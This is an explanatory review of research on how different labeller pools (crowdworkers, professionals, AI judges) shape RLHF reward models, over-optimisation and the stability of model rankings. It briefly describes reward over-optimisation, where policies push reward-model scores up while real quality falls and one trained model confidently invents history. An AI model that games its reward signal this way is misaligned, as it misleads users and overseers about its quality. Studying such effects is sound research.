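In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the source of the labels while keeping the answers the same. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and three kinds of labeller compared each pair.

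The human labellers were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 candidates, 16 passed a test of 25 comparisons by agreeing with the researchers more than 70% of the time. They earned a median of $21 an hour, and the full set of labels cost $3,000.

The second source was a simulated pool of 13 labellers, which Dubois and colleagues created by prompting GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model in different ways. They then replaced half of the pool's labels with random labels, which is equivalent to reversing 25% of them at random. The third source was a single GPT-4 prompt, set to minimise random variation in its labels.

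The researchers measured how variable each source was by checking how often one label differed from the majority of three others from that source. The rate was 35% for the crowdworkers, 43% for the noisy simulated pool and 10% for the single GPT-4 labeller.

They then optimised more and more heavily against each reward model, either by running more steps of proximal policy optimisation or by having the model write up to 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With the crowd's labels and the noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. The win rate peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 steps with the first method and at about 16 answers with the second. With the single GPT-4 labeller, the win rate did not fall, and picking from 1,024 answers misleadingly looked like the best method.

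A further test with simulated labellers separated the effect of randomly reversing labels from the effect of having 13 labellers. When no labels were reversed, the win rate kept rising with either one labeller or 13. Reversing 25% of the labels made the win rate fall, but reversing 17.5% did not. This is good evidence that noise alone can cause over-optimisation when the number of labels is fixed.

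The experiment is weaker evidence about human labellers, because its simulated noise affected easy and hard comparisons alike, whereas people mostly disagree when two answers are close. GPT-4 also judged the models trained on its own labels, so the evaluation would have favoured the same traits as the labels did. A model could therefore have become worse by human standards without the graph showing it.

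Using trained contractors does not prevent over-optimisation either. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with their closely supervised contractors. When they optimised the policy far enough, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. They attributed this to the small number of comparisons and the narrow range of summaries in them. Collecting more labels helps slowly, because doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

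Dubois and colleagues also asked the crowdworkers to judge models trained on each source of labels. The win rates below are against Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Source of training labels | Win rate according to the crowd |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 labeller | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated pool, 25% of labels reversed | 43% |

The noisy simulated labels produced no improvement, while the consistent GPT-4 labels raised the win rate by six points. The crowd's labels did better still, despite being far more variable than GPT-4's, so low noise is evidently not enough to make one source of labels better than another. However, the crowd's five-point advantage has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Some of it may also have come from using the same crowd as judges, since workers who like long answers will prefer a model that has learned to write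 them.

The crowdworkers' preference for longer answers seems to have passed into the model trained on their labels. They chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer containing a list 69% of the time. The model's answers averaged 278 characters before training and 683 after 40 steps of training on the crowd's labels. The crowd preferred this small model to ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to keep its answers short.

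Longer answers can be more helpful, and Dubois and colleagues did not know whether the trained models had become more accurate. In one discouraging example, the models were asked who made Berlin. The starting model gave a single vague sentence about the German people, while the model trained on the crowd's labels wrote a confident history that described Otto von Bismarck, who was Germany's chancellor, as the city's mayor.

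### Filtering out disagreement

Even if noisy labels cause over-optimisation, they can be worth keeping because they still carry some information. In a set of n labels with error rate e, the signal grows in proportion to n(1 − 2e) and the chance error in proportion to √n. Adding a few labels from a less reliable person therefore helps as long as that person's value of 1 − 2e is more than half of everyone else's. If the other labellers are right 84% of the time, their value is 0.68, so labels from anyone who is right more than 67% of the time are worth keeping. This calculation assumes that the extra errors are random and that training counts all labels equally. Giving less weight to unreliable labellers would let a developer keep even weaker ones.

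Stiennon and colleagues' results fit this. Leaving out workers with lower agreement did not help their reward model, and filtering generally made it less accurate. Labellers had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, so the team also tried dropping the least confident labels. Those labels were less useful than the confident ones but still helped.

Another drawback of dropping comparisons on which labellers disagree is that it tends to remove pairs of answers that are close in quality, since people disagree most about these. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this at Google with the data from OpenAI's 2020 project. They took comparisons that several people had judged and made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of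 agreement levels, and one chosen at random.

The reward model trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels best predicted labellers' choices in a separate test set, and the one trained on comparisons with the lowest agreement did worst. Gooding and Mansoor argue that easy comparisons teach a reward model only superficial signs of quality, and that it needs some hard ones to learn finer distinctions. However, the test set was a random sample, so it also contained a range of agreement levels, which probably favoured the models trained on a similar range.

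They also measured the rank correlation between the reward models' scores and the expert ratings in SummEval, the collection of news summaries described in the previous section. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
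| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The spread did best on coherence and relevance, but it did much worse than the high-agreement set on consistency, which measures whether a summary matches the facts in the article. A developer who cares most about accuracy might therefore reach the opposite conclusion to the paper's headline result. The figures may also be unstable, since Gooding and Mansoor describe the random sample as similar to the spread, yet the two differ by 0.34 on consistency.

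In the last step they used the reward models to train a small summariser, and the spread again scored higher on ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is a poor test of quality, because Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with labellers only about half the time on their trained models' summaries, which is no better than chance.

These experiments suggest that agreement is a poor basis for deleting data. Training on the low-agreement set gave poor results almost everywhere, so noise clearly does harm, but deleting every disputed comparison also removes the difficult cases. A filter based on agreement also cannot remove a bias that the labellers share.

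### Games, robots and driving

Developers usually have to ask more people whether a chatbot's training worked. Games and simulated robot tasks have a score or a goal, so researchers can see how labels affect the outcome without asking more people. They can also create a synthetic labeller, a program that knows the true score and always picks the better of two clips.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues used both kinds of labeller in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They took three to five seconds per pair, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. On some tasks, training on these quick judgements worked better than training directly on the true score. The researchers suggested that people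 may reward partial progress in a way that makes a task easier to learn. A label that differs from the true score is therefore not always a mistake.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, tested crowd labels on a larger scale, with about 100 workers who had no experience of robotics or reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the workers instructions and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. They also mixed in questions with known answers and discarded batches of labels that fell below a set accuracy.

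The researchers tested these steps by having five workers label clips of a car turning left, first with only a task description, then with the examples, and finally with the filter too. Each addition improved accuracy, and agreement with the researchers reached 98%. That is far above the rates for chatbot answers, but it covers one driving task and counts only the labels left after filtering. Judging whether a car has turned safely is also easier than judging whether an essay is good.

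The table shows how often the car completed its task after training on the crowd's labels, on synthetic labels, and directly on a hand-written reward formula.

| Driving task | Reward formula | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Cut-in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

The crowd's labels did best on the left turn, where the researchers' eight-factor formula worked poorly. The synthetic labeller followed that formula exactly, including its flaws, whereas the workers could judge the manoeuvre as a whole.

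In the same project, whether crowd or synthetic labels gave better results depended on the training method. Yuan and colleagues also trained simulated robots to walk, hop and run, and scored them from 0 (random movement) to 100 (expert). With one learning algorithm and a simple reward model, robots trained on crowd labels averaged 52 and those trained on synthetic labels averaged 75. When the team replaced the reward model with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, the averages were 72 for crowd labels and 63 for synthetic labels.

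Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared labels from a human crowd with synthetic labels on simulated standing, walking and running tasks. Policies trained on the two sources could perform about equally well even when many of the labels differed. The formula for random reversals predicts this, since scattered disagreements do not necessarily change the order of the clips. Human labels gave better policies early in training, but synthetic labels gave better ones by the end. Training only on comparisons with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the results, as was also the case with summaries.

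### Expert and non-expert feedback in the same task

A direct test of labeller source would involve training the same model twice, on equal numbers of labels from two pools. Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) came fairly close in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, using a simulated agent that had to find its way through four rooms. People saw two positions and said which was closer to the goal. The researchers ran the training with four sources of feedback.

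| Source of feedback | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Volunteers, mostly from computer science and robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One non-expert | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project | 1 | 341 |

The agent learned the task from all four sets of labels, and the researchers report that non-expert feedback did not make it perform worse. The expert crowd had no clear advantage, even though it supplied 69% more labels. However, the Mechanical Turk workers had been screened. They held the site's "master" qualification, and the researchers had rejected 12 of the original 78 participants, mostly through control questions with known answers. The two individuals supplied nearly equal numbers of labels, but comparing one expert with one non-expert gives little evidence about experts in general.

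The training method also protected the agent from bad labels. It came from *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers (Torne, Balsells and colleagues), in which human feedback only determines where a robot explores next. The robot returns to a position that people judged promising, moves around at random from there, and records where it ends up. It then learns from these recordings, since any route it has taken correctly shows how to reach the place where it finished. A wrong label makes the robot waste time exploring somewhere unhelpful, but it does not change what counts as reaching the goal. When Torne and colleagues added large amounts of noise to the labels, learning took longer but still succeeded.

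Training on 2,678 labels from 109 non-experts in 13 countries led to better results than training on 1,670 labels from four people. The larger group may have helped because it was more varied, but it also supplied 60% more labels.

A chatbot has no such protection, because the reward model defines the goal as well as guiding the search for it. Labellers also have a harder task. Almost anyone can see which of two positions is nearer to a target, so expertise could add little in the four-room test. Experts could add more when labellers have to judge a drug dose or the soundness of a legal argument, where a non-expert may be guessing.

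## Whether scores and rankings survive a change of labellers

Suppose careful labellers prefer model M's answers to model N's 60% of the time, which is a lead of about 70 Elo points. A pool that reverses 10% of its labels at random will give M a win rate of 58% and a lead of 56 points. A pool that reverses 25% will give M a win rate of 55% and a lead of 35 points. All three groups rank M above N, but someone who saw the three win rates in separate announcements might conclude that M had changed.

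A new pool of labellers can change the scores without changing the ranking much. In Wu and Aji's study, the 12 kinds of answer spanned 170 Elo points when crowdworkers judged them and 330 when graduates did, but both groups ranked them in a fairly similar order.

A changed workforce may also have contributed to the compressed Elo scores that Anthropic noticed in 2022, although the company mainly suspected a change in how the models chose words. Bai and colleagues thought their workers had probably improved during the project, but that can't explain the compression, because better labellers pick the worse answer by mistake less often, which should spread scores out. Scores could have compressed if workers used to better models had become more demanding, found both answers poor and picked almost at random. The changing workforce also made it harder to judge Anthropic's weekly retraining, because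 part of any apparent improvement might have come from the change in labellers.

Random errors of this kind compress scores but don't change the expected order. To find out when the order changes too, researchers need different pools of labellers to judge the same outputs.

### Translations judged by crowdworkers and professionals

One of the most thorough comparisons comes from machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used news translations from the 2020 WMT competition, with ten versions of each test set, including some by human translators. The Chinese–English set had 2,000 segments (roughly sentences) and the English–German set had 1,418.

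Crowdworkers and professional translators rated the segments from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect) and could see the rest of the document. Each segment got one rating from the crowd and three from the professionals. A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per segment. The usual penalty was five points for a major error and one point for a minor error.

The Chinese–English results were as follows, with ranks in brackets.

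| Translation | Crowd rating | Professional rating | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) | 3.43 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) | 3.62 (2) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5) | 4.03 (3) | 5.03 (3) |
| WeChat AI | 4.99 (8) | 4.02 (4) | 5.13 (4) |
| Tencent | 5.04 (6) | 3.99 (5) | 5.19 (5) |
| OPPO | 5.07 (4) | 3.99 (5) | 5.20 (6) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1) | 3.98 (7) | 5.34 (7) |
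| DeepMind | 5.07 (3) | 3.97 (8) | 5.41 (8) |
| DiDi | 4.91 (9) | 3.95 (9) | 5.48 (9) |
| Online-B | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) | 5.85 (10) |

The crowd gave higher scores in a narrower range, from 4.83 to 5.11, while the professionals' ratings ran from 3.89 to 4.34. The rankings also differed. Human B came second with the professionals but seventh with the crowd, and the crowd's top choice was a machine system that the professionals ranked seventh. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings is about 0.33, mostly because both groups put the same two systems last. Among the other eight translations, the correlation is about −0.3.

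Some of the crowd's order is probably chance. The five translations that the crowd ranked third to seventh all scored between 5.03 and 5.07. If ratings of a single translation typically vary by about one point, the difference between two averages over 2,000 segments has a standard error of about 0.03, so the order of these five means very little.

However, chance and noise can't easily explain why the human translations ranked lower with the crowd. The professionals rated Human B 0.26 points above the best machine system, while the crowd rated it 0.08 points below the machine system it scored highest. Noise would have shrunk every gap by about the same proportion, but the crowd's gap between the best and worst machine systems (0.28 points) was twice as large as the professionals' (0.14). Apparently the crowd could tell some of the machine systems apart but gave little credit for whatever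 made the professionals prefer the human translations.

Freitag and colleagues think that crowdworkers favour literal translations because such translations are easy to check against the original. The best evidence is an English–German translation called Human-P, which linguists made by rewording an existing translation as much as possible. Professionals ranked it third, behind the two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation, while crowdworkers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations.

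Otherwise the English–German order mostly held. Both pools chose the same top two and the same bottom four, and the rank correlation was about 0.94. The translations also varied more in quality than the Chinese–English ones, with professional ratings from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. Wider gaps are harder to reverse and take fewer ratings to measure. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking from error-marking would take about 950 ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English.

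Factors besides the labellers' profession may have contributed. The crowd supplied a third as many ratings per segment, and each professional pool had only six members, whose shared habits could shape the result. Still, the six professionals who gave ratings and the six who marked errors produced nearly the same ranking by different methods, so that ranking is at least repeatable. The two groups agreed much less on individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5.

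The competition's own results also show that qualified judges don't guarantee a good ranking. For English–German, WMT had used a mix of researchers and translators, who put Human-P last of the ten. Their order has a rank correlation of about 0.43 with the professionals' error-marking order, against 0.90 for the crowd's. WMT's procedure was weaker than the crowd's. It collected fewer than one usable rating for every two segments and rated different documents for different systems.

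This is a reason to be careful with claims that a model writes better than people. In 2022 Anthropic hired professional writers to write exemplary answers, and its crowdworkers preferred the answers of the company's best model about 57% of the time. That is a lead of only 49 Elo points, and Bai and colleagues urged caution about it. No professionals judged the same conversations. If professionals had judged them and had differed from the crowd as the translators did, the writers might have been preferred to the model.

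### Opposite verdicts, identical rankings

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared how crowdworkers and experts judged answers from AI models. The data came from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons covering six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

Each pool had only two people, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The two experts gave different labels on about half the comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers gave the same label, as did the two experts. On 9.2% of these, the pools picked opposite winners. On another 14.4%, one pool picked a winner and the other called a tie.

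Jha then ranked the six models by their average results and got the same order with the experts' labels as with the crowd's.

A smaller comparison used items from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations on set questions, that both its creators and recruited experts had judged. On 246 items where the members of each group agreed among themselves, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, and again they ranked six models identically. Because this compares researchers with experts, it provides no further evidence about crowdworkers.

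It's tempting to read the 9.2% as a measure of how differently experts and crowdworkers think, but noise alone could produce about as many reversals. Suppose both pools want exactly the same thing, there are no ties, and every labeller picks the better answer 82% of the time. Both members of a pool will then be right on 67.2% of comparisons and wrong on 3.2%. Among the comparisons where each pool is unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

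2 × 0.672 × 0.032 / (0.672 + 0.032)² = 0.087

or about 9%. An error rate of 18% is close to the rough estimates for OpenAI's labellers in 2020, so it isn't far-fetched.

The models' win rates are better evidence that the pools differed. Switching from the experts' labels to the crowd's changed win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The models averaged about 3,500 comparisons each, so chance alone would typically produce shifts of about one point. The pools probably favoured different models, but only slightly.

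Jha also found that the pools disagreed about as often when the two models were close in quality as when they were far apart. Their labels differed on 48% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51% between the most widely separated. However, these figures include comparisons on which a pool was split and an arbitrary rule chose its label, and those rules had a large effect.

### How a tie-breaking rule changes the result

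When the two experts prefer different answers, the researcher needs a rule for which answer counts as the experts' choice. Jha tried several rules on all 10,461 comparisons.

| Rule for a split pool | Pools named opposite winners | Models that changed rank |
|---|---|---|
| Record a tie | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
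| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The same labels therefore gave reversal rates from 2.5% to 29.8%. Under the rule that prefers A, a split between the experts counts as a vote for A, so if both crowdworkers chose B, the comparison counts as a reversal even though one expert agreed with them. The 2.5% comes from counting every split as a tie. The pools can then choose opposite winners only on the 2,885 comparisons where both were unanimous, but the 265 or so reversals are divided by all 10,461 comparisons. Dividing the same reversals by 2,885 gives the 9.2%.

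The last rule in the table moved four of the six models. Jha treats this as an artefact because MultiPref's labels favour position B by 1.78 to 1 and the mirror-image rule changed nothing. That is reasonable, but a rule that favours one position should affect all models about equally if each appears in both positions equally often, which may not have been the case here. A researcher who had chosen that rule could still have reported that experts and crowdworkers rank models very differently.

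### The risk with more models

Six models may have been too few, and too far apart, to reveal any effect of changing the labeller pool. Jha estimated the effect on a longer leaderboard.

Two neighbouring models swap places if changing the pool of labellers raises the lower model's score, relative to the higher one's, by more than the gap between them. In MultiPref, the difference between two models' score changes had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If the score changes are normally distributed, models 4.3 points apart have a 5% chance of swapping, and models 0.8 points apart have a 38% chance.

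Jha then imagined more models spread evenly over the same range of win rates. The third column below follows from the 2.6 points, and the last is Jha's estimate.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 99.9% |

The risk is higher here because the models are closer together and more pairs could swap places. Ten models form nine neighbouring pairs. If each pair has an 80% chance of keeping its order, the chance that none of them swaps is roughly 0.8⁹, or 13%.

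To support the calculation, Jha repeatedly drew random samples of the real comparisons and rebuilt both rankings. At least one of the six models changed place in 28% of the samples, which matches the first row of the table. But the table assumes even gaps of 4.0 points, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With the real gaps, the same method gives about a 60% chance of at least one swap. Resampling keeps the original labellers, so it may not measure quite the same risk, but the match doesn't validate the method.

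The calculation also assumes that each model's shift is independent of the others. If the crowd likes long answers and two neighbouring models both write them, both will gain, so they are less likely to swap places. But models on public leaderboards often cluster more tightly than the evenly spaced models in the calculation, which makes swaps more likely. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but there is little reason to doubt the direction.

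"At least one swap" is also an easy criterion to meet, because a swap between the 19th and 20th models, which few people would care about, counts as much as a change at the top.

### Close races on public leaderboards

Evidence from larger leaderboards supports the idea that models with close scores swap ranks easily. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. They estimated how much each vote affected the score gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores.

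Removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena changed which model ranked first. The top two models were both versions of GPT-4, and the removed votes were losses by the second-placed one to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Huang and colleagues deliberately picked the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied.

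They ran the same test on MT-Bench, and on versions of both benchmarks in which an AI model had done the judging.

| Benchmark | Votes removed, human judges | Votes removed, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 9 of 49,938 (0.018%) |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) | 40 of 2,400 (1.7%) |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because experts judged it and because its 80 questions were designed to separate models. The AI columns suggest that the difference comes mostly from the questions and the models. Replacing people with an AI judge changed the percentage modestly on either benchmark, while switching benchmarks changed it about a hundredfold or more. MT-Bench also ranks only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depended on the gaps between scores.

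Random votes can also reorder closely ranked models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of Chatbot Arena votes with random ones to imitate visitors who don't care which answer wins. Of the three models they tracked in a list of 64, one stayed 21st, one rose from 39th to 34th and one fell from 36th to 41st.

This result is compatible with the rule that random errors preserve the order, because the rule describes the average over very many votes. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of about 55,000 comparisons. If a model has 1,500 comparisons and 150 of them become random, its win rate will typically move up or down by about half a percentage point. On a crowded leaderboard, that can change its rank by several places. The test covered only three models, and nobody knows how many real visitors vote carelessly.

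People's tastes can also differ within a single hiring channel. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 Prolific participants in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. Each participant talked with two models at once for at least three turns, then chose between them. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to such participants.

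A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. The two smaller figures also include chance variation, so chance probably doesn't account for most of the 2.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall with a probability of 95.6%, but Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34. Magistral Medium came tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

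All these participants came through one website and did the same task under the same rules. Two crowds with different age profiles could therefore rank models differently, and a study comparing a young crowd with older contractors might mistake an effect of age for an effect of training.

### New labellers for InstructGPT

OpenAI tested whether InstructGPT's success depended on the particular people who labelled its training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that held-out labellers, who had supplied no training labels, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had. The two groups also ranked the different kinds of model similarly.

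This was an easy test to pass, because the gap between the models was so large that only a strong bias could have put GPT-3 ahead. For example, a new pool that shared the training team's 85% preference for the largest InstructGPT model, but reversed a quarter of its labels at random, would still have preferred that model 67.5% of the time.

In a second test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four, and checked how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They did this five times, leaving out a different group each time. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by the labellers left out.

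The fall of 2.8 percentage points suggests that the reward models had learned a little about individual labellers' habits, but mostly what the labellers had in common. Two members of the training team agreed 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted the choices of a labeller it hadn't been trained on almost as well as another labeller would have. But what the labellers had in common could include bias as well as good judgement. A bias from OpenAI's instructions would be present in all five groups, and learning it would raise a reward model's score on this test.

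These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of a few people. They don't show how physicians or lightly supervised crowdworkers would have ranked the same models, or whether any pool of labellers could reliably distinguish two versions of InstructGPT that were close in quality.

### AI judges that lean towards one pool

Many researchers now use an AI model as the judge and justify this by reporting how often it agrees with people, but the rate of agreement depends on which people they ask.

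Jha used three AI models with downloadable weights to judge samples of MultiPref. Two were from the Qwen family and one was from Google's Gemma family. Each model saw every pair of answers in both orders. The figures below cover the comparisons on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
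| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma 4 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd, by margins that chance is unlikely to explain. Jha's main preplanned analysis, which used all the comparisons, found smaller margins of 2.2 to 4.3 points, and the results for two of the judges were compatible with no difference.

More seriously, the judges reversed their verdict on between 24% and 45% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. When Jha changed only the format in which one judge had to answer, that judge's verdict matched its earlier one just 47% of the time.

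It isn't clear why the judges leaned towards the crowd. The experts' labels may have been noisier, which would make them harder for anyone to match. Jha proposed this explanation but then withdrew it because, if it were right, the most consistent judges should have leaned the most, and they leaned the least. With only three judges and overlapping margins of error, that pattern could be chance, so the explanation may be worth reconsidering. Jha also suggests that the models may have learned crowd tastes from crowd labels during training, but nobody has tested this.

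An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), supports the same conclusion. It used 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, with two AI answers to each. GPT-4 agreed with registered dietitians on 64% of the diet questions and with clinical psychologists on 60% of the mental health questions. It agreed with lay people from Prolific about 80% of the time. With 25 questions per field, the gap between its agreement with experts and with lay people is four or five questions in each.

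The professionals' explanations give a plausible reason for the gap. They often preferred short, clear answers and objected to harmful advice, such as a diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to prefer detailed answers and overlooked some of the errors. Telling it to act as an expert raised its overall agreement with the professionals by only four points, or one question.

But AI judges don't always agree with the crowd. Haldar and colleagues had two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the SummEval news summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the models' ratings matched the experts' fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.48 and 0.64. The crowd's ratings had barely matched the experts' on coherence and relevance, and had done worse than chance on consistency. On fluency, the models also did worse than chance, with negative alphas.

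Differences in how people use a rating scale can lower alpha, so those crowd figures may exaggerate the disagreement. *SummEval* (2020), the dataset's original paper, instead used an ordinary correlation, which ignores such differences, and still found almost no relationship between the crowd's average scores and the experts'. On these summaries, an AI judge was a better guide to the experts' opinion than the crowd was. This may depend on the task, since a judge can check a summary against the article in front of it, whereas judging dietary advice takes outside knowledge.

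A researcher who replaces people with an AI judge is therefore choosing which pool of labellers' judgements to approximate, possibly without knowing which. Jha recommends that anyone who reports an AI judge's agreement with humans specify who those humans were.

### When a ranking is likely to hold

A simple formula brings together the effects of noise and bias. Suppose two models each face the same opponent, and M's true win rate is higher than N's. The gap that a pool reports is roughly

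reported gap = k × true gap + (bias towards M − bias towards N)

Here k is 1 for a pool without random errors and falls towards 0 as errors increase. If 10% of labels are reversed, k is 0.8. The two bias terms are the percentage points that the pool's tastes add to each model's win rate.

Suppose M's true lead over N is 10 points and k is 0.5. With no bias, the pool reports a lead of 5 points. If the pool's tastes add 8 points to both models, the reported lead is still 5. If they add 2 points to M and 8 to N, N leads by 1. With that same bias but a true lead of 30 points, M would still lead by 9.

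A ranking is most likely to survive a change of labellers when the gap between models is large, as with InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. Ordinary noise can erase a lead of one or two points, and small differences in taste between labellers can reverse it.

A bias does little harm to the ranking if it affects all models alike. Of the six professionals who marked errors for Freitag and colleagues, the most lenient gave Chinese–English translations an average of 3.50 error points and the strictest gave 6.27, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst translations. But each professional judged all ten versions of the documents they received, so their strictness affected every version. If one person had judged only Human A and another only Online-B, the ranking could have reflected the difference in their strictness.

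Scores and rankings are more likely to change with the labellers when models differ in length, tone or style, because pools of labellers tend to disagree about such features. This is probably why the human translations were vulnerable to such a change, as they differed in kind from the machine translations, which mostly resembled one another.

A short ranking is safer than a long one mainly for someone who needs the whole order to hold when the labellers change. For someone choosing between two models, the gap between their scores and how differently they write matter more than the number of other models ranked.

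Comparisons between training methods need particular care because one method may have trained a model to suit the preferences of the same pool of labellers that judges it. This may have happened in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4 supplied both the training labels and the evaluations. A developer who changes the training labels and the judges at the same time can't tell whether the model improved or the new judges prefer what the new labels taught it.

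## How to design a fair comparison between pools

Most published comparisons of labeller pools change several things at once. When contractors and crowdworkers give different labels, the contractors have often also had different instructions, a different website and higher pay, and sometimes different items to judge. Even Freitag and colleagues, who gave crowdworkers and professional translators the same segments and the same scale, collected three times as many ratings per segment from the professionals.

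Differences in task layout alone can produce a gap between pools. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned 917 American crowdworkers from Prolific to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The tweets and definitions stayed the same, but the two questions appeared together, on successive screens or in separate passes through the tweets. Labellers who saw both questions on one screen called 26.8% of tweets hate speech, compared with 33.5% for those who checked all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language. If a researcher had given the one-screen version to crowdworkers and the hate-speech-first version to contractors, the pools would have seemed to differ by almost seven percentage points even if their members judged alike.

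The effect of training is also easy to confuse with the effect of labeller type. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed how publications describe their labelling and found that training was reported in only 18% of cases. The true share is probably higher, especially for contractors, who are often hired because researchers can work with them more closely. Only one publication mentioned training experts. A study comparing contractors with crowdworkers may therefore give the contractors an unreported training advantage. A study that includes experts may put them at a disadvantage if they are untrained, because knowing a subject doesn't teach anyone how to use a labelling scheme.

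### Choosing the quantity to compare

One pool can be better than another in some respects and worse in others, so researchers need to choose what to compare before they collect labels.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat items and get several labels per item within each pool | A bias that the whole pool shares |
| Accuracy | Use items with checkable answers | Differences in taste |
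| Reward-model quality | Test predictions on labels kept out of training | Bias in those labels, and what happens when a policy pursues the score |
| Final policy | Have people and independent checks judge its answers | Which feature of the labels caused the result |

In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's labels were far more consistent than the crowd's, so a study of consistency alone would have favoured GPT-4. But crowdworkers preferred the model trained on the crowd's labels.

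Researchers should also decide how large a difference would matter. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two pools are alike, because a small study can miss real differences. A test of similarity needs limits on the difference, such as three points either way, and should count the pools as interchangeable only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within those limits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing AI models that sets such limits in advance. It also includes a null test, in which the correct result is no difference, and positive controls, in which researchers know a difference exists.

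A researcher could test the analysis by splitting one pool of labellers at random and comparing the halves as if they were two pools. The analysis should find no difference. Replacing a tenth of the labels in one half with random choices would then show whether the analysis can detect a modest rise in noise.

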